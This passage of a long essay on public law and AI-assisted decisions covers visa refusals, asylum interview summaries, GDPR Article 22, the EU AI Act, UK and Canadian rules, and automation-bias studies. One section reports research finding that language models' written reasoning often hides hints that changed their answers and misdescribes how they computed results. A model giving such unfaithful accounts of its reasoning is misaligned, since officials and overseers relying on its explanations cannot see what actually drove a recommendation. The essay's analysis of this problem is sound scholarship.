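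Under *Chenery*, it matters what the officer used. A table that the software saved when it scored her is good evidence of how it reached 82. But if the officer never saw the table, the office can't later present it as the officer's ground for refusing.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write the missing paragraph about the confession, and it can also write an explanation of why it recommended refusal. Research published in 2025 gives reasons to doubt that such an explanation describes what produced the recommendation.

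In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and others looked like leaked answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning usually presented the answer as if the model had worked it out from the question.

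If a "high risk" label in a visa file changes the model's recommendation, the draft reasons may still discuss only the applicant's savings and travel plans, and the officer would not learn that the label had mattered.

Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the activity inside a smaller Claude model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. That explanation was plausible, but it did not match the calculation they had observed.

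Some tests have had better results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and whether B is further south than A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and invented a different justification each time. One small OpenAI model did this in 13% of pairs, but the rate was below 1% for several stronger models. Developers have since replaced all these models, so an agency would need to test the one it uses.

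People also misreport their own reasons. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the position of the pair.

The law requires officials to give reasons they are prepared to defend, but it has never required a scientifically accurate account of their own minds. Text from a language model can become an official's reasons in this sense if the official considers it, agrees with it and adopts it.

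### A job the applicant never had

In February 2026 Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University. The letter said that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming, and it described those duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), she had never done such work or claimed to.

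The letter carried a notice that the immigration department had used generative AI in processing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. The notice also said that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in haroldbasset's Slashdot post, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Adé's lawyer thought the software had hallucinated the job and asked to see what the officer had seen. The department insisted that a human officer had made the decision. It reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

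According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the department also says that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. That is hard to reconcile with the notice, unless preparing material for a decision doesn't count as deciding. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* makes roughly this distinction, listing "creating summaries" among everyday administrative tasks that are low in risk and outside the decision-making process. But the stated ground for refusing Adé was the description of her duties. If software wrote that description, it supplied the reason for the refusal, whoever made the final decision.

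A court could easily have quashed this refusal under *Vavilov* without knowing anything about the software, because the reasons contradicted the evidence. Adé could spot the mistake because she knew what her job was. If the letter had instead described her laboratory work accurately and added two plausible sentences on why it fell short, she could still have disputed the conclusion. But neither she nor a judge could have told from the letter whether an officer had compared her duties with the requirements. The notice about verification would have given the impression that someone had made that comparison.

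### Summaries of asylum interviews

In Britain, the Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two trial periods from 2024. Caseworkers who had the summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts than a comparison group, a saving of 32%.

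Specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or left information out. Even so, 23% of users surveyed, probably about six of the 26 who responded, were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

The evaluation found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, and none of the caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the caseworkers had seen only summaries that passed the specialists' check, and the stockings experiment suggests people don't always notice what influences them.

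Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, reports in its investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that all asylum caseworkers got it in April 2026. Specialists now check only a sample of its summaries. Between April and July they examined 203, and 22% failed the initial assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second stage they examined 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample.

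Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the tests were different. Under the Home Office's current rule, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on this cannot make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. The new rates may therefore not count omissions like that of the agent's confession.

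The 203 summaries are about 0.3% of the roughly 70,000 cases that Open Rights Group estimates the Home Office handled in those months. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the share checked could be higher. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth.

The government says the tool is only an aid. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) says caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. The Home Office also says it regularly monitors the tool's performance and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's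 inspections.

Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because a good summary can help someone read the full text faster, and caseworkers in the pilot said it reminded them of the claim. But a caseworker in a hurry could save far more time by reading only the summary, and the Home Office would find that difficult to detect.

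Asylum seekers are not told that software summarised their interviews and, according to Illingworth, can correct the interview record but not see the summary. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports that a legal opinion commissioned by the campaigners concluded that the failure to inform asylum seekers is probably unlawful. No court has ruled on the question. For now, someone who loses has to compare the refusal letter with their own evidence. That comparison will reveal the gap if a summary left out an episode of torture and the letter doesn't mention it either.

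### When specific reasons cost nothing

The comparison becomes less useful if software also drafts the reasons. In *Mehrara*, the Canadian court held that it could tell whether an officer had considered relevant evidence from "the presence or absence of an analysis" of it in the reasons (Justice Battista, quoted in Administrative Law Matters). That inference was sensible when officers wrote their own reasons. An officer who explained why the agent's confession was unconvincing had almost certainly read it, because inventing a specific response to an unread letter was difficult, but language models can now write such a response easily.

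Suppose a visa office refuses 1,000 people who each made one main argument, and its officers properly read 800 of the files. When officers write the letters, they discuss the main argument in 90% of the cases where they read the file and 10% of the cases where they didn't. The office then switches to software that drafts each letter from the whole file and discusses the main argument 90% of the time, whether or not the officer read the file.

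| | Officers write the letters | Software drafts the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that discuss the main argument | 740 | 900 |
| Officer had read the file | 720 (97%) | 720 (80%) |
| Letters that ignore it | 260 | 100 |
| Officer had not read the file | 180 (69%) | 20 (20%) |

With the software, a judge should think there is an 80% chance that the officer read the file, both before and after reading a specific letter. A letter that ignores the argument is also no longer evidence that the officer skipped the file, although it may still be inadequate under *Vavilov*. The boilerplate that helped applicants win some of the Chinook cases would become rarer, so applicants would lose their easiest proof of inattention even though officers were no more attentive.

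An agency could reply that this doesn't matter, because courts review reasons and the new letters contain better ones. The reply has some force, because people deserve an answer to their arguments, and a draft that sets out the agent's confession might alert an officer who would otherwise have missed it. In *Baker*, the court also accepted a junior officer's notes as the reasons for a senior officer's decision.

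But the junior officer in *Baker* had dealt with the case, so the law could treat the notes as a person's thinking about it. *Vavilov* also requires the decision-maker to justify the decision and holds that a reasonable outcome cannot stand if the official reached it on an improper basis. If an officer refused the wedding guest because of the 82 and signed a thoughtful draft about her finances, the draft concealed the basis of the decision.

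The *Chenery* rule would not prevent this, because it is aimed mainly at reasons given after the decision, and a draft written before the officer signs looks like a reason given at the time. American courts have occasionally examined whether a stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the evidence showed that this reason was contrived. After he had decided he wanted the question, his staff looked for a department that would request it. The judges could see this only because the challengers had obtained internal emails and testimony, which someone contesting a single visa refusal is unlikely to get.

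Galetta and Hofmann's approach would help a little. If a letter had to list the data behind the decision, it would disclose the score, the label and the summary. An applicant could check that list more easily than a claim of careful consideration, but the list still wouldn't show what the officer thought of those items.

The draft with the officer's changes would be better evidence. A rewritten paragraph on the confession would show that someone had engaged with it, though an unchanged draft doesn't prove that the officer failed to think, since a careful officer may agree with every word. In *Mehrara*, however, Battista treated working notes as evidence of the officer's thoughts, which he considered "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing the reasons. Administrative Law Matters connects this with deliberative secrecy, the general rule that protects officials' internal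 deliberations from courts unless there is some sign of illegality.

That rule made more sense when the letter was good evidence of what the officer had considered. If a court still wants to infer consideration from the letter, it needs to know who or what wrote it. In the wedding guest's case, the visa office should at least have to produce the software's draft alongside the version the officer signed.

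## What do statutes require of the human reviewer?

Most of the rules so far come from judges, but legislatures have also written rules for decisions made with computers. Some give people rights, such as the right to have a human look at their case. But many of those rights apply only when a machine decides alone, so an agency can avoid them by adding a person to the process, even one who does very little.

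Suppose the visa software recommends 10,000 refusals a year. If it sent the refusal letters itself, all 10,000 applicants would have these rights. But if an officer spends 20 seconds approving each refusal, or about 56 hours a year in total, the office can claim that a human decided and that none of the applicants has these rights. Some laws make it much harder than others to avoid the rights this way.

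### Article 22 and the credit score

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and public authorities. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions made with explicit consent, decisions needed for a contract, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Daly points out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that many kinds of safeguards could count as suitable, so a government can avoid the ban fairly easily through legislation.

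The EU's Court of Justice considered the word "solely" in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA gave OQ a poor score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

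The court treated the score as the decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise OQ could have been left without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA could have refused to give one because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A visa office that buys risk scores from a supplier could leave applicants in the same position.

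After the ruling, an agency gains much less from adding a token human reviewer. If officers refuse 98% of applicants who score above 70, the wedding guest's score of 82 probably counts as the decision, even if an officer signs the letter. If they refuse 60%, the answer is unclear, because the court did not say how strongly officers must rely on a score for it to count as the decision. The ruling is also about scores, so it offers less help to someone whose officer relied on a bad summary.

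The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between the member states later dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so Article 22 is unchanged for now.

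### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates the tools themselves, including those that only advise a human. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in migration, law enforcement and access to essential services. These rules apply to providers, which develop the systems, and to deployers, which use them, as the visa office would.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

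In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the law should regulate automation bias directly or only require awareness of it. They also argue that focusing on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This is a serious weakness for public offices, because a software company can put a warning on the screen but cannot change a target of 75 decisions a day.

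The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The visa office must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and tell applicants that a high-risk system was used to help make the decision. A public authority may not use such a system unless it is registered in an EU database.

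The notice would help the wedding guest most, because she would learn that there was a score to ask about. The staffing rule is less certain to help her. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an office could argue that it decides how long officers spend on each file. An applicant could reply that an officer with three minutes per file does not have the necessary support.

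Article 86 of the EU AI Act also lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it adversely affected their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the decision need only be based on the output, an officer's signature doesn't remove this right, though it might remove one under the GDPR. AlgoSoc argues that the right may still have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR's own right to an explanation.

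The AI Act's threshold is also a problem, because Article 6 exempts some tools in the listed areas if they do not materially influence decisions, for example when they only do preparatory work. Tools that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, so it would not cover the risk score. But the supplier of a summary tool could claim that its product only prepares the file, even though a summary that leaves out the agent's confession may decide the case.

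### A deadline that moved to 2027, or 2030

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system discussed here. Older systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030, unless someone significantly changes their design before then. The same regulation weakened a staff training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" as best they could, and now they need only take measures to support its development.

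According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay followed problems in preparing technical standards and guidance. Several member states had also not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain systems. Postponing duties that nobody could properly check is understandable, but people will keep receiving decisions from these offices in the meantime.

Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that only part of the Act was postponed. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is outside that part, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part. An authority could therefore argue that no visa tool legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then. Someone refused a visa could answer that lawmakers would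 have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. The second argument seems slightly better in court, but it is hard to explain a right that depends on a definition that does not yet apply.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

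Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A signature alone is therefore not enough, and the office with the 20-second approvals would have trouble showing that its officers were meaningfully involved.

If there is no meaningful involvement and the decision is significant, the authority must have safeguards that let the person:

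- receive information about the decision
- make representations about it
- get a human to intervene
- contest it

Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, face tighter limits. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to close the loophole or widen it.

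The same section of the Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore avoid that label if an intelligence officer could have intervened but never looked at it, which would not be enough for a visa officer. Police forces have the stricter test, but they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

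The data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what meaningful involvement takes. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

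The reviewer should do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. People who only designed the system don't count as meaningfully involved, and neither do those who only enter data for it, so Australia's aged-care assessors would not count, however careful their assessments. The ICO also expects organisations to record what the human did.

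The ICO is consulting on the draft guidance and will use it to inform a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

One part of the draft fits badly with the law on fettering. In the ICO's view, a system doesn't make a decision when it only applies a rule set by a human, such as a business's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards. The wedding guest's score evaluates her as a person, so a refusal based on it would be covered. But if the office programmed its computer to refuse everyone with an earlier refusal, it could argue that its managers had made the decision when they wrote the rule. In judicial review, the same argument would amount to admitting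 that nobody had considered her case.

### Canada grades the decision

Canada's federal government has used a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It applies to systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so adding a human does not exempt a system. The directive is an internal government policy, although departments are expected to follow it. Daly described the version in force in May 2023, and the government revised the directive in 2025.

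A department starts with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In the 2023 version, 48 questions measured risk and 33 covered what the department was doing to reduce it. The answers determine the system's impact level, based on how seriously and permanently it could affect people's rights, health, economic interests or the environment. The four levels range from I, for effects that are small, brief and reversible, to IV, for effects that are very serious and permanent.

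The requirements increase with the level. At the lower levels, a system may decide without a human, and a general FAQ page can be enough explanation. At the higher levels, a human must make the final decision, people must be able to intervene at specific points, and anyone refused a benefit or service must get a meaningful explanation with the refusal.

This is a sensible way to use officials' time, but it depends on grading the harm correctly. Daly suggests that Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact, because the authorities could reverse its debts. People who paid debts they did not owe might not have seen the effects as so reversible. The directive also did not address automation bias, did not apply to provincial governments, and provided no sanctions for departments that ignored it.

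Canadian courts can sometimes do what the directive does not. In *Barre* (2022), a minister used photo comparisons to argue that two refugees from Somalia were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits. The refugees suspected that the comparisons came from facial recognition software, which is known to be unreliable for Black women. The decision-maker refused to look into this and took away their refugee status. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mainly because the reasons for refusing to inquire were inadequate, and the refugees didn't have to show that anyone had broken the directive.

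### The United States and Australia

In the United States, the main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum. It requires stricter practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This test is closer to *SCHUFA* than to the word "solely", because it depends on how much the decision rests on the output.

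OMB's memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people a timely human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. OMB can put pressure on an agency that falls short, but someone the agency has detained or refused would still have to rely on the Constitution or a statute such as the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the decision.

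Australia's framework is still a proposal. In 2023 the Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent law for automation in its services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024.

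Narrower Australian amendments to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to state in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. This includes programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, so the rule should cover many tools that only advise an official. The rule doesn't require the official to do anything.

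### Four points of comparison

| | When is a human required? | What must the human be able to do? | What must the authority record? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | For significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Decide without drawing too strongly on a score | No specific record of the human's part | Data protection authorities and the person affected |
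| EU AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | To oversee every high-risk system | Understand, interpret and override it | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Supervisory authorities; the person can ask for an explanation |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | On request, if no human was meaningfully involved | Change the outcome before it takes effect (draft guidance) | How the human was involved (draft guidance) | The ICO and the person affected |
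| Canadian directive | For final decisions at the higher levels | Make the final decision | A completed impact assessment | The government itself, without set sanctions |
| US memorandum | To oversee high-impact AI, and to hear appeals where appropriate | Oversee and intervene, with training | Testing and an impact assessment | OMB and the agency itself |
| Australian proposal | Not settled | Not settled | A public explanation; rules open to experts | Possibly a new monitoring body |

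### Where the statutes ask for more

The biggest advantage of the AI Act, the Canadian directive and the American memorandum is that they require work before the tool affects anyone. A court usually becomes involved after an applicant has lost, and only if that person sues. These rules may also require an agency to test a system even if it could have defended its ignorance in court under the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

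Statutes can also require records that serve as evidence. In *Mehrara*, the Canadian immigration department could delete Chinook's output every day without losing the case on that ground. Under the AI Act, a European deployer of a high-risk system would have to keep its logs for at least six months. A lawsuit can easily last longer, and a log of what the software did does not show what the officer read. But a lawyer who acts quickly could at least request the logs.

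Regulators can also look at many cases at once. The ICO could ask the visa office how often and how quickly officers approve the tool's recommendations, without waiting for the wedding guest to complain.

### Where they ask for less

The AI Act mostly regulates what an overseer can do. A trained officer with an override button and full authority could approve every recommendation without opening a file, and the provider would still have met its duty under Article 14. Courts, however, ask whether the officer used that authority. In *Lavender*, the housing minister had the authority to reject his colleague's objection, but he lost because he had decided in advance not to use it.

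Britain's draft test comes closer because it requires a real assessment each time. But the reviewer has to take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based. Read literally, that includes the facts behind the score of 82 but not the agent's confession. An officer could satisfy that part of the test by carefully checking the old refusal, the travel history and the calculation, without reading the guest's main argument. Public law is stricter because an official must also consider relevant facts that the tool left out.

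British data protection law allows many automated decisions as long as a human is available afterwards, but it doesn't change who holds a statutory power. If Parliament gave the visa decision to an immigration officer, an automatic refusal may comply with the safeguards in Article 22C and still be unlawful because no officer made it. A human review a month later might not make the refusal lawful, particularly if the reviewer only checked whether the software had worked.

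If an office says its officers were meaningfully involved but the evidence shows 20-second approvals, it has probably broken data protection law by failing to provide the safeguards. The same evidence would help an applicant argue in judicial review that nobody considered the case.

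## Do officials decide for themselves when a machine advises?

Legislators who require a human reviewer expect that person to notice when the tool is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice, first in laboratories and later with working officials. The results vary widely, partly because officials can agree or disagree with a tool for good or bad reasons.

### Four officers and one tool

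Suppose the visa software recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two countries. In 100 of the files, 50 from each country, there is a good reason to grant the visa. Four officers each work through all 1,000 files.

| | Recommendations overridden | Wrong refusals avoided | Visas granted without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and judges it well | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
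| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Overrides only for the first country | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The first officer agrees with the tool 900 times and is justified every time. The second officer relies on it too much. The third and fourth, like the first, override the tool 10% of the time, but the third is guessing and the fourth is biased.

The second officer also shows how the research differs from the law. A researcher who measures accuracy would count 900 of that officer's decisions as correct, but a judge who knew that the officer had not read the files would say that all 1,000 applicants had been denied individual consideration.

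### Experiments with invented cases

Research on automation bias began with aircraft crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) summarises it for lawyers. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice. A 2012 review of 74 papers found the bias in many fields, but until recently hardly anyone had looked for it in public administration.

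Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this question in three experiments with a total of 2,854 participants in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read an evaluation of each teacher and saw a number predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a human expert had.

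People were not more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments. The participants in the third were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm. Shortly before that experiment, the Dutch press had reported widely on a scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks, partly by nationality. Kazim and Tomlinson note that the experimenters thought this had made people warier.

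This design can't rule out over-reliance, because an official who accepts any number without question, whether from a colleague or a computer, would show no automation bias in the experiment.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' names. Participants were more likely to follow a low prediction for a teacher with a traditionally Moroccan name than for one with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. It happened whether the advice came from a human or the algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

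*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found something similar without involving ethnicity. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations of a mock predictive policing system when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Such officers would resist some bad advice, but also good advice that contradicted a prejudice.

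Experiments on predicting crime have mostly used members of the public. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes one experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own.

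### A randomised trial with real defendants

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether the arrested person can leave jail on a signed promise or must first deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the scores and the recommendation.

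*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Commissioners agreed with the tool in 76% of cases when they saw its recommendation and in 70% when they did not. The recommendation therefore changed, on balance, about six decisions in a hundred, and someone who knew only the 76% figure would have greatly overestimated its influence.

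When commissioners disagreed with the tool, they were usually more lenient. Seeing its recommendation did not measurably improve their accuracy. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, because it recommended bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail than the commissioners did. A language model tested as a replacement for the commissioner also did worse than the human.

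An average can hide effects that cancel out. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the scores made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men the tool rated as risky.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores had a modest effect on commissioners' decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But this did not bring the improvements the county had hoped for. About 28% of people in hearings where the commissioner saw the score went on to commit a new offence, compared with 27% in the other hearings, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates,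 days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues have two tentative explanations. The tool was poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, in which case even a perfect tool could have achieved little.

The commissioners were clearly not rubber-stamping, but that does not prove they weighed each case carefully. Officials took shortcuts long before they had software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

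### Advice from language models

A language model produces an argument, which may be harder to resist than the few numbers the Wisconsin tool produced. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI.

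This is good evidence that trained professionals can follow fluent bad advice, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work, because the researchers chose the errors and the participants had no patients waiting. OpenAI has also replaced that version of ChatGPT. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their users could get less practice at finding them.

The Home Office's asylum pilot is the nearest government evidence on AI summaries, but it could not show how caseworkers react to a bad summary because they never saw any that had failed the specialists' check.

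### Override rates in the field

Some agencies have recorded how often their staff reject a tool's output. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the assigned group but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. Clerks said this was because they lacked time and feared repercussions from their supervisors, and some believed the process was objective.

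Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners for risks such as violence and reoffending. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its result in about 3.2% of cases. But staff also answer the questions from which RisCanvi calculates the risk. Someone who thinks a prisoner is safe can therefore influence the result before seeing it, and then has no need to override it.

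American judges disagree with their tools much more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

The difference between Polish clerks and American judges probably has more to do with their jobs than with the software. A judge has high status, hears from lawyers on both sides and rarely has to explain to a manager why they disagreed with a score. Most visa officers work in conditions more like the clerks'.

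A high rate of agreement can be very weak evidence that officials rely on a tool if the tool nearly always gives the same advice. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 court appearances from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release on a simple promise to return in 88% of cases. A judge who released everyone on such a promise, without looking at the assessment, would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

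### When the scores were wrong

Checking whether officials override the right cases requires knowing when the tool was wrong. A software fault made such a check possible in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

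For some time after the launch, the system wrongly read certain records as zero, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

The workers did use the tool. The county still investigated about 45% of reports, but it chose different ones. Before the launch, workers investigated 58% of the cases the tool would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71%.

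However, the workers still used some judgment of their own. When the screen showed "mandatory", they investigated 66% of cases overall but only 57% of those labelled this way by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited these families also offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

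This is the most encouraging field evidence, but it has limits. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Except at the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, which is the kind of error that would hurt the wedding guest in a visa office. The correct score was also only the tool's estimate, which could be wrong about the family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the conditions helped. The workers had heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If the tool had displayed its own version of the family's history, the workers might have trusted it instead of opening the records.

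### Good overrides and biased ones

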